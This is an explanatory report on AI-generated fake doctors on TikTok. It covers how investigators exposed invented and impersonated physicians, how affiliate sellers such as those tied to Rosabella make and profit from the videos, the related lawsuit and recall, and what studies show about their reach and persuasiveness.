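# AI-generated fake doctors on TikTok

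## What the fake doctors are and how they were found

An AI-generated fake doctor is a figure in a video, made with artificial intelligence, who looks and talks like a physician, dietitian or other health professional. Some are invented, while others use the face or voice of a real doctor, copied by a stranger. Both kinds give health advice on social media and often end by promoting a supplement. In 2025, journalists, fact-checkers and security researchers published a series of reports about fake doctors on TikTok.

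In a typical video, someone who at a glance looks like a real woman appears in front of a photo of an attractive young doctor and says, "Thirteen years as a coochie doctor and nobody believes me". ("Coochie" is slang for the vagina, so she is claiming to be a gynecologist.) She then lists tips that have nothing to do with gynecology. The Daily Dot's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ are scamming TikTok with fake credentials and bad advice* describes videos that recommend a pineapple and cucumber salad to clear out the gut, and the herb lemon balm in place of Ozempic, a prescription drug that many people take to lose weight. Viewers who want a recipe often have to leave a particular comment first. indy100's *AI-generated 'doctors' share fake credentials and questionable advice on TikTok* (2025) mentions one clip with almost three million views and 36,000 comments asking for recipes and where to buy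 them.

The woman is an artificial presenter from Captions, an app that began as a tool for subtitling videos and later added such presenters. Javon Ford, a cosmetic chemist who runs a beauty brand and has a large TikTok following, came across her face in the app, which listed her as Violet among dozens of other ready-made figures. Ford typed in a script and the figure recited it. The Daily Dot dates one of his demonstrations to February 23, 2025.

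The claim of 13 years' experience was also false, and viewers could tell without the app. New York Post's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ are duping TikTok users with fake medical advice* (2025) describes an account on which one woman claimed 13 years as both a "coochie" doctor and a "butt" doctor, and a second account that used the same woman. One commenter remembered Violet as a dentist and a nurse. The Nigerian fact-checking organization DUBAWA looked at a batch of these videos and found different faces giving the same tips: fig seeds rubbed on the breasts to make them perkier, ice water on the face for sharper cheekbones, and again lemon balm for weight loss. DUBAWA describes many such claims as unscientific. The videos it checked were not labeled as AI-generated.

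### Invented doctors and copied ones

Violet is an AI avatar, a computer-generated person that speaks whatever script its user supplies. Avatars are not improper in themselves, and companies sell them openly for advertising. An avatar becomes an invented doctor when someone gives it a made-up identity as a medical professional.

A deepfake of a real doctor is video or audio altered or generated with AI so that the doctor seems to say something they never said. Karan Rajan, a British surgeon with 5.3 million TikTok followers, is one victim. EBU Spotlight's *‘Deepfake epidemic’*, a fact-check from the European Broadcasting Union, is about an advertisement that used his manipulated image to sell a food supplement.

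Writers on the subject use "deepfake" for both invented doctors and impersonations of real ones. The security company ESET uses "deepfake doctors" mostly for invented ones, while Henry, in *Deepfake “doctors” are a problem*, an article for the American Medical Association, uses nearly the same phrase for fakes that impersonate physicians. Scholarly usage is no narrower. *Artificial Intelligence Physician Avatars for Patient Education* defines deepfakes as media in which software has digitally altered a person's face or voice, but also counts wholly synthetic people among what deepfake systems can produce. A figure for "deepfake doctors" can therefore cover either kind or both, so it's worth checking which before comparing it with another figure.

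An invented doctor may also have the face of a real person who isn't a doctor. Caleb Kruse, an advertising specialist, used a woman's TikTok video to teach his followers how to spot an avatar. According to the New York Post, she later confirmed that she was real but said a company had made the video with AI after asking to clone her likeness. A person who licenses their face this way may not know that a customer will later use it for a fake gynecologist.

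A real doctor whose likeness appears in a fake video can deny having made it. Exposing an invented doctor is harder, because there is nobody to deny making the video and investigators have to show that the person does not exist. They have done this by finding the same face presented with several incompatible careers, or by finding it in an app's catalog.

### From stock photos to talking avatars

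Sellers on TikTok were using images of doctors to promote products well before they had AI avatars. Olivia Little, a researcher at Media Matters for America, a left-leaning nonprofit that monitors the media, has followed the practice for years. In *TikTok scammers are deceptively editing real users' weight loss videos*, Little (2021) described accounts that sold a "weight loss coffee" and used stock photos of medical staff as their profile pictures. Others kept reposting one clip of an apparent doctor nodding and smiling, as if reacting to before-and-after footage, some of which they had taken from ordinary users.

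Two years later, merchants on TikTok Shop, the app's built-in store, were posting split-screen videos that showed a fat-burning cream or a tooth whitener in use on one side and a partly artificial doctor nodding in approval on the other. Little (2023), in *Deepfake doctors are selling sketchy health products on TikTok*, concluded that the merchants had apparently downloaded videos of real TikTok doctors and laid new faces over them. The faces flickered at the edges and the shadows were wrong. Stronger evidence came from the scrubs, some of which were embroidered with the names of real doctors whose faces didn't match those in the videos. The new face on one of the three, Dana Brems, seemed to be that of the singer Selena Gomez. These videos don't fit either definition very well, since the sellers kept the real doctor's body and credentials and replaced only the face.

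The fake doctors on TikTok Shop in 2023 did not talk, but some on other platforms already did. *Fact check* (2023), by the German broadcaster DW, examined AI doctors on Facebook and Instagram, including one who promised that chia seeds would get diabetes under control. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, told DW that such videos were easy to recognize because the picture was static and only the mouth moved. Copies of real doctors were also improving. In a September 2024 NDTV report, the AI expert Henry Ajder said that doctor deepfakes "really took off this year", referring to videos for older audiences that copied familiar television doctors. One of those doctors, Hilary Jones in Britain, hired an investigator to track the videos.

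Around the start of 2025, a new kind of figure appeared on TikTok that could deliver a whole script with passable expressions and gestures, and any paying user could pick one from a list. A nodding doctor can only approve of whatever the seller shows in the other half of the screen, but a talking one can describe a career and give a few free tips to earn trust before introducing the product. The seller can change the doctor's specialty by retyping a line of the script, so the gynecologist in one video is the proctologist in the next. The seller also no longer needs footage of a real doctor, so the new videos lack the embroidered names and other leftovers that had given the 2023 videos away.

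Ford pointed to avatars' lips that lagged behind the sound, and Kruse to eyes that opened too wide and pauses in odd places. But viewers notice these flaws after they have been warned. One commenter wrote under Ford's video, "I may have fallen for it!"

### The reports of 2025

Ford's demonstration dealt with one app. The first of the year's larger investigations appeared on March 4. *Scammers seem to be using deepfake and AI-generated influencers on TikTok* (Little, 2025) described what looked like a network of accounts selling wellness products in the same format. Little used reverse image search, which looks for other copies of a picture online. An account named Holistic Health Finds showed a woman selling batana oil for hair growth and presented her at different times as the wife of Korea's best-paid plastic surgeon, a former Victoria's Secret model, and a doctor. The search found the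 same woman in videos from other creators and brands, in nearly the same clothes and position. Other faces also appeared on several accounts under different identities. One was presented both as a doctor and as the sister of the actress Zendaya's stunt double.

A shared face does not prove that a computer made it. Sellers could have passed around footage of one hired actress, so Little was right to use "seem" in the title. The search does prove that the life stories were false, since no one person could have lived all of them. Little found "numerous" accounts but gave no total, and doctor was only one of many roles the figures played, so the article does not show how many fake doctors TikTok had. The article did have a quick result, as all the accounts in it appeared to be gone from the platform by March 10.

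Rolling Stone magazine reported on the videos the same month. Science Feedback's *Beware of AI-generated doctors giving health advice on social media* (2026) places that report among the earliest on the subject. Rolling Stone relied on people who had come across the videos. Its main source, according to Attack of the Fanboy's *AI Doctors Promoting ‘Health’ Products Flood Social Media Platforms*, was Cathy Pedrayes, a content creator who saw a "butt doctor" recommend an Amazon supplement for iron deficiency while she was scrolling through TikTok over the holidays. That video had more than 5.2 million views. The article also says that Ford traced several of the doctors to Captions, and that the app's avatars seem to be altered footage of real people.

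The removals of March 10 may have had only a limited effect. According to the summary, Media Matters reported that similar accounts quickly reappeared after TikTok had taken some down, and a TikTok spokesperson conceded that it was a challenge to keep watching for new ones.

ESET's researchers in Latin America warned about more than 20 TikTok and Instagram accounts whose videos followed one pattern, in which a talking avatar, often in a corner of the screen, gives health or beauty tips and steers the viewer toward a product. OECD's *AI Deepfake Misinformation on TikTok Impersonates Health Experts* (2025), an entry in a public register of AI incidents, dates the warning to April 11 or shortly before and notes a similar one from Kaspersky, another security company. One avatar was presented as a gynecologist with 13 years of experience, and ESET's researchers found it in the avatar library of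 the app that had produced the video.

A match in a catalog proves that a doctor is invented, and it is about the best evidence anyone produced that year. Stiff lips and strange pauses are matters of judgment, and they will disappear as the software improves. ESET does not name the app, but the gynecologist it found claims the same 13 years of experience as the one Ford exposed, which suggests that two investigations on different continents had found the same script.

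ESET also followed the link from a video in which an avatar praised a "natural extract" as superior to Ozempic and promised dramatic results. The link led to an Amazon page for "relaxation drops" that mentioned none of the benefits falsely promised in the video. Some of the other videos promoted unapproved drugs or fake cures for serious illnesses, and a few used the likeness of well-known real doctors. ESET doesn't say how many of the 20-odd accounts it found were on TikTok, or how its researchers searched for them.

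In August, CBS News' *How AI doctors are flooding the internet with false health advice* (2025) focused on copies of real doctors, which the physician Celine Gounder discussed on American television. The network's best-known case was Joel Bervell, a doctor who corrects medical myths online. According to Veronica E.'s *The online "doctor" you’re watching might not be real*, Bervell found a video that appeared to show him promoting a product he had never endorsed. The face was almost a perfect match, but the voice was not his.

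CBS News found more than 100 such videos, a widely repeated figure that covers more than TikTok. 1440's *Deepfake videos impersonating real doctors are spreading false medical advice*, a short digest of the reporting, places the videos "primarily on Instagram and TikTok", while Veronica E. mentions Facebook and YouTube. Neither gives a figure for any single platform. The CBS figure also can't be added to ESET's total, because CBS counted videos and ESET counted accounts, and a single account may post dozens of videos.

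All of these numbers are minimums, and the methods used to find the fakes probably bias the sample. People mostly spotted the invented doctors by noticing a reused face, outfit or opening line. ESET notes that the same kind of tool can make an avatar from short footage of anyone, and every method described here would have missed a seller who did that and wrote a new script. Among copies of real doctors, those of well-known ones are probably easier to discover. Bervell and Rajan are well known online, so a fake of either has a fair chance of reaching someone who recognizes it as fake, while a family doctor with no following might never learn of a copy.

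In December 2025 the British fact-checking organisation Full Fact reported in *Revealed* on deepfakes of academics promoting supplements on TikTok and Instagram. In 2026 Indicator identified more than two dozen accounts with AI-generated medical professionals across five platforms, and Science Feedback found 18 on TikTok in only a few hours, starting from a search for "doctor advice".

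## How the videos are made and how they earn money

Fake-doctor videos often earn money through affiliate marketing, in which a seller pays outsiders a commission on sales made through their links. On TikTok Shop, the video can include the link, so a viewer can order capsules as soon as the invented doctor recommends them.

Harry Chang, a content creator from New Zealand, has publicly explained how he makes such videos. One of his clips promoted a supplement brand called Rosabella, and in February 2026 he posted a YouTube video about it titled "This AI TikTok Shop Video Made Me $67,420 (Here's How)". 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements* describes what he did and the company he did it for.

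### From a copied script to a commission

Chang copied the script from a video by another account, liverboosthub11, and changed it to present the supplement as something people in Asia or Africa had long used but few Americans knew about. Mallory DeMille, who studies the wellness industry and covered Rosabella for the podcast *Conspirituality*, told 404 Media that many such videos reuse stories that have already worked for real wellness influencers.

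Copying probably also explains why so many of the doctors in the 2025 reports gave the same tips and claimed the same 13 years of experience. Their accounts may still have had different owners. Science Feedback makes this point about accounts with matching names and profile pictures, and quotes Indicator's observation that bad actors "often copy scripts or rip entire videos from each other".

Chang then generated two speakers, both Black women. One stands in the foreground in a surgical mask and points up at the other, who is on a stage in a pink dress. The masked woman asks why nobody is talking about what the woman on stage said, and viewers keep watching to find out what it was. For the speech, Chang picked "Latisha 1" from a list of synthetic voices he had created earlier, which had labels such as "Sad Black Woman in Car". He matched the voice to the pictures in an ordinary video editor.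 The clip, "Nigerian SECRET to CLEAN LIVER!!", got 1.3 million views.

ESET exposed the fake gynecologist by finding her in an app's avatar library. That method would not work on the masked woman, because Chang generated her for this clip with Google's video model Veo 3.

Chang chooses a speaker's age to suit the buyers. He calls "elderly health" extremely profitable in the United States, where, he says, people over 35 worry about their health and get no free care. In one video he showed three older-looking AI speakers, one selling Rosabella's beetroot powder, and said people listen to older people because they seem wiser. He advised anyone selling to a 50-year-old to "make your avatar 50 years old". Other sellers seem to think the same way. Kaur's *Your Wife Won't Recognise You* reproduces the text of a July 2026 New York Times video investigation, whose reporters reviewed hundreds of AI-generated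 supplement ads. Many of the ads appeared to target older women, and some showed doctors in fake offices with fake diplomas on the walls.

In the last step, the affiliate earns a commission. According to a TikTok help page from April 2025, sellers can set the commission anywhere from 1% to 80% and offer it to chosen creators or to everyone. TikTok Shop does not require sellers to send samples, so an affiliate can recommend capsules they have never seen. EMARKETER's *AI reshapes TikTok Shop's affiliate playbook* warns brands to expect AI-generated videos about their products if they offer commissions to all creators.

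To earn Chang $67,420 at a 10% commission, the rate TikTok uses in its own example, one video would have had to sell about $674,000 worth of supplements. At 50%, about $135,000 worth would have been enough. 404 Media doesn't give the rate and says only that the video "apparently" earned him tens of thousands of dollars.

### Boasts and better evidence

The $67,420 figure is Chang's own claim. He also claims a profit of $51,000 a month in another video's title, which ends with "feels illegal". Luca Washenko, Rosabella's founder, has claimed larger sums. In a video urging people to work with the brand, he said "we paid out over $400,000 last month to creators" and that individuals had made more than $300,000. At a gathering of creators, he said some had become millionaires through Rosabella, and he called Chang up on stage and gave him a Rolex.

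Both men had reasons to exaggerate. Washenko was recruiting, and Chang makes videos for people who hope to earn what he says he earns. Even if the $400,000 is accurate, it would cover everyone the brand paid that month, not just people making fake doctor videos. According to the lawsuit described below, Rosabella used paid human influencers as well as AI characters.

A job listing is better evidence of the scale. On LinkedIn, Washenko lists himself as the founder of MNY Ventures, which uses Rosabella's logo there. MNY Ventures advertised for a video editor to make "10 high-quality AI videos per day" from preset scripts and styles. One editor who met that target five days a week would make about 2,600 videos a year. A company has little reason to overstate the workload to applicants, but the listing shows only what the company wanted, and it doesn't mention doctors.

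A Chinese agency with 40 employees and hundreds of accounts told The New York Times that it produces around 1,200 AI videos a day for brands on TikTok Shop, at about $10 each. The agency's figure includes videos for toys and electronics as well as supplements. Vivi Yi, who spoke to the reporters, declined to show them any supplement ads, saying that would violate her contract with the brands.

If a video really costs about $10, a seller can post dozens that few people watch and still profit if one spreads. At that price, deleting a video also does less to deter the seller, who can replace it for another $10.

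### Humann's lawsuit against Ambrosia Brands

Rosabella belongs to Ambrosia Brands. In February 2026 Humann, a competitor that sells a beetroot supplement called SuperBeets, sued Ambrosia over the TikTok videos. Humann alleges that Ambrosia directed and influenced the creation of hundreds of TikTok Shop videos and ads in which AI-generated "doctors" oversold its products, and that "all or nearly all" of those doctors are fictitious. One example is a June 14, 2025, post by the account poormaninla. It has the same layout as Chang's clip, with one speaker in medical scrubs introducing another, but here the second speaker is a doctor in a white coat.

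Humann also alleges that Rosabella used a private channel on Discord, a group chat service, to coach creators extensively in making AI-generated TikTok ads. According to Humann, the creators then earned a commission whenever someone bought through their links.

Humann's legal theory is false advertising. According to the New York Times investigation, no federal law limits the use of synthetic people in advertising, so Humann challenges what the fake doctors claim about beetroot. It says the claims are unfounded and hurt the company by undermining public confidence in other beet products, including Humann's.

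Supplement makers do not officially defend such ads. *The Council for Responsible Nutrition Responds to NYT's AI Wellness Influencer Investigation* (McEvoy, 2026) quotes the council, a trade body, as calling fake health experts and illegal disease claims "clear violations of the law". The experts consulted in *When the influencer isn't real* (Stern, 2026) consider brands responsible for keeping endorsements truthful even when the spokesperson is synthetic. It is less clear whether a brand is responsible for a video that an affiliate made.

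Ambrosia's defense is that third parties made the videos. In court filings, it says that Humann "fails to allege any facts that plausibly show" that Ambrosia induced or materially contributed to what they did. In the passage that 404 Media quotes, Ambrosia does not dispute that the doctors are fake.

This defense is harder to believe because Washenko called himself one of the lead coaches on the brand's Discord server and rewarded Chang in front of a crowd. The job listing suggests that the business also wanted AI videos from its own staff. All of this is hard to reconcile with Rosabella's earlier statement to 404 Media that it did not use "any AI-generated accounts" to promote its products. But the coaches could have taught people to make AI videos without telling them to invent a doctor. The Discord messages could show what they told creators to do.

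404 Media reports no ruling or settlement and says it is unclear whether the marketing was illegal or whether a competitor can win a case like this. Several of the YouTube videos disappeared after its reporter asked for comment. Washenko and Ambrosia did not respond. A person replying for Rosabella wrote that the brand had no active affiliate program at the time.

### The Rosabella recall

According to the US Food and Drug Administration's *Outbreak Investigation of Extensively Drug-Resistant Salmonella* (2026), the agency recommended that Ambrosia recall all Rosabella capsules of moringa, a powdered leaf. Ambrosia agreed to recall only certain lots, and did so on February 13, 2026. 404 Media's full headline describes Rosabella's supplements as "Recalled By the FDA", but the company carried out the recall itself, and it covered only those lots.

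In *Ambrosia Brands, LLC Recalls Rosabella Moringa Capsules Because of Possible Health Risk*, posted on the agency's website, Ambrosia said it had sold the capsules through its own site and TikTok Shop since February 2025. It also said the recall affected none of its other products, so the beetroot products in Humann's lawsuit were not included.

The contamination is well established. *Investigation Update* (2026), from the US public health agency CDC, counts ten people in eight states who fell ill with drug-resistant Salmonella. Three went to the hospital and none died. Officials interviewed eight of the ten, and seven of those eight had taken the capsules. An unopened sample from one patient's home contained the outbreak strain. The CDC declared the outbreak over on April 1, 2026.

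Nine of the ten patients were women, and all ten were between 61 and 78. They resemble the audience Chang described, but they're weak evidence about who buys Rosabella, because Salmonella tends to make older people sicker and the count leaves out people who recover without a test. The outbreak also doesn't prove anything about the fake doctors' claims, since a contaminated supplement can be advertised honestly.

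### Wellness Nest and the missing link

Investigators connected Rosabella's founder to a man who made the videos, but they had much less evidence about Wellness Nest, an American supplement company whose products appear in deepfakes of real doctors and academics, including the Liverpool professor David Taylor-Robinson. Full Fact found that many of the accounts posting these deepfakes linked to the Wellness Nest website. The French newspaper 20 Minutes and the British broadcaster LBC had already found the same connection in the summer of 2025. 20 Minutes reported on deepfakes of prominent French people, and LBC on deepfakes of the late Michael Mosley, a television doctor.

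Wellness Nest pays affiliates. Some of the web addresses contained a referral code, which companies commonly use to work out whom to pay for a sale. Full Fact therefore thought these might be affiliate links, but could not confirm that they belonged to a formal program. Some accounts also had "Wellness Nest" in their names, but anyone can put a company's name on an account.

The company told Full Fact that "these affiliate accounts are 100% unaffiliated with Wellness Nest". It also pointed to an earlier statement that it had never used AI-generated content and had strict rules for affiliates. It said that it asks creators to take down content when it finds a violation, but that as a small team it "cannot control or monitor affiliates around the world".

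These statements don't fit together very well. If the accounts have no connection with Wellness Nest, its difficulty in supervising affiliates is irrelevant. But the company may have paid for sales that a deepfake brought in if some of the accounts are affiliates. Wellness Nest did not tell Full Fact whether the links were part of the affiliate program, whether they had produced any sales, or whether it had ever dropped a partner for posting deepfakes, though Full Fact asked.

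Full Fact also found a blog with instructions for using deepfakes to earn money from Wellness Nest, including supposed guides to avoiding detection. The company did not answer when Full Fact asked whether it knew about the blog. Strangers in several countries could have followed the instructions and made similar videos for the same product without dealing with the company.

Nobody has shown publicly who made the Wellness Nest deepfakes. The makers could be affiliates with a direct agreement, people who signed up through a third party, or someone else. A referral code may identify the person who gets the commission. Outsiders can't match the code to a name, though the company or whoever runs its affiliate program presumably can.

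### Earning without a product

Several of the 18 TikTok accounts that Science Feedback found did not openly sell anything. Science Feedback suggests their owners may have wanted to build a large following and make money from it later.

One way these accounts can earn money is through TikTok's Creator Rewards Program, which pays creators for videos that do well. TikTok's *Introducing the New Creator Rewards Program* (2024) says creators must be at least 18 and have 10,000 followers and 100,000 views in the last 30 days, and their videos must run longer than a minute. The Blog Herald's *TikTok's Creator Rewards Program and YouTube's new watch-hour wall* (2026) gave the same thresholds in September 2026. Several of the accounts had far more than 10,000 followers, and the videos that Science Feedback analyzed ran longer than a minute.

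TikTok's payment formula also seems to suit fake doctors. It gives more weight to videos that match popular searches, and people often search for health advice. It also rewards comments, which may be another reason some of the avatars make viewers comment before giving them a recipe.

TikTok's Creator Rewards Program is for "high-quality, original content", and a copied script with a generated speaker fits that description poorly. Storrito's *How TikTok's AI Rules Affect Creator Rewards Program Eligibility* says that TikTok excludes fully AI-generated videos. This is not firm evidence of such a rule, because Storrito sells a scheduling tool for social media and TikTok's 2024 announcement contains no such ban. Even if the rule exists, TikTok could apply it only to videos it recognized as AI-generated, and the accounts that Science Feedback found generally did not label theirs.

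The program is also open only to creators in certain countries, including the United States, Britain, Germany and Brazil. The Spanish fact-checking organization Maldita, which investigated AI-generated protest videos, reported that people elsewhere can get around this limit. Science Feedback says the 18 accounts it examined could be eligible for the program, but does not report that any of them received money from it.

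An owner can also sell the account with its followers, and the buyer can switch from health tips to a scam or political influence. Science Feedback cites Indicator's February 2026 reporting on this kind of reuse but does not identify any sale of a fake-doctor account.

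## How many people the videos reach and what harm is known

Nobody has published the total number of AI-generated fake doctors on TikTok or of people who have watched them. The existing counts come from fact-checkers, journalists and a marketing agency, and each counted something different.

### Accounts, followers and views

For its February 2026 report, Science Feedback, a nonprofit that checks scientific claims, searched TikTok for "doctor advice" and then followed the app's account suggestions from one fake doctor to the next. Most of the 18 accounts it found had several hundred thousand followers. Two of the most popular videos on one account, healthvibes888, drew more than 14 million views.

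The search shows that fake doctors were easy to find, but not how common they were. TikTok suggests accounts that resemble the one a user is looking at, so a search that starts from a fake doctor will tend to turn up more of them. View counts also overstate how many people the videos reach, since one person can watch a clip more than once and another can scroll past it after a second or two.

The 18 accounts included deepfakes of real doctors. Science Feedback recognized Garth Davis, a weight loss doctor, and Paul Zalzal and Brad Weening, two orthopedic surgeons who host the podcast *Talking With Docs*. The podcast had warned its Facebook followers about such videos in January.

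That same month Indicator, an investigative outlet, reported on more than two dozen accounts with over 8.5 million followers or subscribers in total. The accounts were on Instagram, Facebook, Threads, TikTok and YouTube, but according to Science Feedback the vast majority were on the first three, which belong to Meta. TikTok's share of the 8.5 million is therefore probably small. One account, whose avatar is a "Dr. John Valentine" in surgical scrubs, had more than 1.3 million followers, or about 15% of the total.

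The largest audience figure covers only Facebook. Maldita.es' *From Doctors to Healers* (2026) describes 232 Facebook profiles and pages, in English and Spanish, that post AI-generated health advice and together have more than 81.5 million followers. Many of them feature grandparents or healers. Only 84 of the accounts (36.2%) published videos in which AI-generated characters posed as doctors, and 37 presented themselves as a doctor's account. The 81.5 million is therefore an upper limit on the followers of the fake doctors in this sample, and it may include the same person several times.

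The problem also exists on Facebook. The accounts there tell viewers to comment with a particular word to receive an ebook, much as TikTok avatars offered recipes in 2025. All 29 Spanish-language doctor accounts published misinformation about illnesses, and about four in ten made unsupported claims about cancer, for example that coffee can stop it.

### What Hallam's 40% means

In July 2026 Hallam, a British digital marketing agency, published an estimate of how common AI-generated videos are in TikTok search results. It used a new account to reduce the influence of earlier viewing, and entered 25 search terms about health, money, education, careers and public information. Hallam reviewed the 1,198 top videos by eye and flagged 235 of them, about 20%, as showing signs of AI. Among the health videos, it flagged 40%.

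That 40% is the average of five search terms. Hallam says it looked at the first 50 videos for "health tips", and if it did the same for the other four, the numbers work out like this:

| Search term | Share flagged | Videos flagged out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Health tips | 84% | 42 |
| Fitness | 44% | 22 |
| Doctor advice | 28% | 14 |
| Nutrition tips | 24% | 12 |
| Mental health tips | 18% | 9 |

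The 40% figure for health is based on about 99 flagged videos out of 250, and 42 of the 99 came from one search, "health tips". Without that search, the average falls to 28.5%. The search closest to this report's subject, "doctor advice", produced about 14 flagged videos. Science Feedback also used that term. Hallam sampled the top results of particular searches, which are not necessarily the most-viewed videos, although The Next Web's *AI-generated ‘doctors’ peddling fake cures on TikTok are a ‘huge danger’* describes the 40% as a share of the "most-viewed health videos" on the platform.

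Even the 14 were not necessarily fake doctors. Hallam looked for "signs of AI-generated or AI-assisted content", including synthetic voices, repetitive scripts, caption styles and AI-generated music. The count could therefore include a real physician who added AI-generated music to a clip, or an animation of a liver with a synthetic narrator. It could also have missed a very convincing avatar. Hallam's description of its method mentions no second reviewer and no test on videos of known origin, so we can't tell which kind of mistake was more common.

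Hallam also did not count false claims, so an AI-generated video that recommends more sleep counts the same as one that promises to cure diabetes. Hallam mentions a finding that 52% of top mental health tips on TikTok contained misinformation, but that comes from separate research on different videos.

Hallam also emphasizes that people shared the AI videos about 9% more often, with an average of 7,856 shares against 7,221, but they got 36% fewer likes and 37% fewer comments. These averages are poor evidence that fake doctors spread faster than real ones, because they cover all 25 terms, including "saving money" and "memory hack", and a few very popular clips could account for the 9% gap.

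In *How You Ask Shapes What You Get*, Jamie, Hosseinmardi and colleagues (2026) tested TikTok's search with questions about breast cancer and found that the results depended heavily on how the query was worded. In May 2026 they set up 30 new accounts, ran 84 queries and collected 9,020 results, which an AI model checked for possible misinformation. The model flagged 3% to 4% of the relevant videos when queries asked for other patients' stories, 6% to 7% when they used medical language, and about 54% when they asked for alternative remedies or expressed distrust of doctors.

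Jamie and colleagues did not count AI-generated videos, so their percentages can't be compared with Hallam's. But if changing the wording of a search can change a result from 3% to 54%, searches for five health terms can't represent all the health videos on TikTok. Searches also leave out people who see the videos without searching, as Cathy Pedrayes did when she came across the "butt doctor" while scrolling.

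TikTok rejected the study, according to The Next Web, objecting that Hallam is a marketing agency with commercial interests and that its results do not reflect the platform accurately. The first objection is true but weak. Hallam benefits from the publicity because it advises brands on search and social media, and its study ends with advice to brands. But TikTok has a commercial interest in the answer too, and Hallam published its method. Anyone can search TikTok for "health tips" and look at the first 50 videos.

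The second objection is stronger, because 25 searches do not represent the platform. TikTok is in the best position to produce a representative sample, but the reply The Next Web quotes contains no competing figure.

### Whether viewers are fooled

An Instagram video in which Dr. Valentine tells people to soak their feet in hydrogen peroxide to reset the immune system had more than 275,000 likes. Taylor Coffman, an actor who writes about health, told Indicator about an argument over Dr. Valentine in which a relative answered, "this is a doctor and you're not". The Next Web reports that John Whyte, the head of the American Medical Association, has described a fabricated video of a doctor that fooled her own mother.

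Comments under the videos are weaker evidence. Maldita.es quotes a viewer who wrote "Thank you for your advice, doctor" to a Dr. Alejandro Gómez, who claims that four fruits starve cancer cells. That viewer seems to have believed in him, but most of the other comments there were just the word "NATURAL", which viewers had to post to get a free ebook. A high number of comments may mean only that many people wanted the ebook.

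Experiments can separate these things better, though the ones below didn't use TikTok's fake doctors. In *Applications of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Strabismus Surgery Video-Based Education*, a study of videos that prepared patients for eye surgery, patients generally had difficulty telling that the videos, which featured avatars of ophthalmologists, were AI-generated. They had little reason to be suspicious, since the videos were part of their medical care. People scrolling through TikTok may be more wary or pay less attention.

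Copied voices are also hard to detect. *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation* cites an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which listeners took a cloned voice for the real speaker's in about 80% of cases. When they had to say whether a voice was artificial, they caught the AI-generated ones only about 60% of the time. This matters most for deepfakes of real doctors, because an invented doctor has no original voice to compare with.

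People may trust an AI-generated doctor even when they know it is AI-generated. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Credibility of AI generated and human video doctors*, surveyed adults in the Chinese city of Changsha. They showed 294 people AI-generated pictures of doctors aged 25, 40 and 60, showed 300 others pictures of real people of the same ages, and asked how credible each would be in a health video. On a scale from 3 to 15, the median score in both groups was 14 for the 60-year-old and 12 for the 40-year-old. The 25-year-old had a median score of 10 as an AI image and 11 as a real person.

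The participants could tell which doctors were artificial, so the survey did not measure whether people can recognize them. The participants also judged still pictures with the ages written on them. But the preference for older doctors fits Harry Chang's reason for using older-looking speakers.

*Effects of Health-related Deepfakes on Misperceptions* (Lee and Hameleers, 2025) is the closest test of whether people believe a fake doctor's particular false claim, rather than just trust the doctor. The researchers invented a Dr. Sarah Jones of the World Health Organization, who claimed that drinking cold water after a meal causes cancer. They filmed an assistant delivering the claim and replaced her face with that of a real doctor from a YouTube video. Of 308 American adults, about a third watched the 38-second deepfake, a third read the same claim from Dr. Jones as text, and a third saw a post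 about a meteor shower.

Afterwards, all of them rated their agreement with three statements from 1 to 7, with 7 meaning complete agreement. One was that cold drinks after meals can cause diseases like cancer, and the other two were milder statements about water and digestion. The average rating was 3.10 for people who had watched the deepfake, 2.63 for those who had read the text, and 2.41 for those who had seen the meteor post.

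The video had a modest effect, and the average viewer still leaned toward disagreeing. The gap between video and text was only just statistically significant (p = .048) after the researchers adjusted for what people already believed about cancer. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026) point out in their research review, *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, that the gap was not significant without the adjustment. Both versions named Dr. Jones as the source, so the comparison measures the effect of using video but not the effect of attributing the claim to a doctor. The data are from May 2021, when deepfakes were much cruder.

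Other research is mixed on whether deepfakes mislead people more than older formats do. *Can deepfakes manipulate us?*, another review, found just six studies that compared them. In four, deepfakes were no better than text at planting false memories or seeming credible. In the other two, people rated deepfakes as more credible and vivid.

The white coat may be less persuasive than The Next Web claims when it writes that "the fabricated white coat is what does the persuading". *A Feasibility Study on Usability and Trust among Population Groups* (2025) tested a medical avatar that answered a patient's questions. The hospital uniform seemed to contribute least to people's trust, though its effect was still positive, and the written answer at the bottom of the screen contributed most. A named authority may matter more than clothing. Baydili and colleagues describe an experiment with 120 people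 by Xie and Li, in which AI-generated health news was harder to detect when it came from an authoritative source.

Better evidence that an artificial presenter can change people's health beliefs for more than a few minutes comes from an attempt to correct false ones. *Durably Reducing Belief in Women's Health Misinformation Through Culturally Adaptive AI Videos* (2026) used openly AI-generated presenters for people with low literacy, and checked their beliefs again two and three weeks later. The effect of false claims might last as long, but the experiment did not test that.

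### Purchases and injuries

The investigations of fake doctors counted accounts, followers and videos, but not buyers. Most of the sales figures that exist are boasts by people who profit from the trade, and they don't separate customers who believed a fake doctor from those who would have bought the capsules anyway. A popular video may also sell very little. One widely shared clip promoted an anti-aging remedy called "Hyalethinap Plus Pro Max", but Hallam could find no trace of it online.

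The information on injuries consists mainly of warnings. Emma Runswick, deputy chair of the British Medical Association's council, called on platforms like TikTok to do more to "stop the rise of dangerous fake medical advice". Frankie Swords, NHS England's national medical director, said that many clinicians report "an increasing number of patients who feel worried and confused due to false advice". Both statements appear in The Next Web's article about the Hallam study. Runswick's statement doesn't describe any patients. Swords describes an effect on patients, and worry is itself a harm, but the quote covers false advice of every kind and includes no figures.

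*Hospital warns of AI-generated videos falsely showing doctors endorsing weight loss products* (Pye, 2026) reports that Guy's and St Thomas', a London hospital trust, warned patients about videos that appeared to show its doctors using and recommending weight loss patches. The trust checked the names and found that none belonged to its staff. It called the videos fraudulent, but this does not establish that they injured anyone. The American Medical Association warns, in the article by Henry, that patients may see content that "can cause serious harm".

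EMARKETER's *Health misinformation fuels treatment refusal and weakens doctor-patient trust* summarizes a survey of doctors by the Physicians Foundation and Medscape about misinformation in general. In the survey, 49% of doctors said that misinformation often or very often makes patients less likely to stick to their medication or treatment, and 45% said the same about patients refusing recommended care. These are doctors' impressions of their patients, and a patient who refuses a treatment may have got the idea from a relative, a podcast or a real doctor rather than from an AI-generated one.

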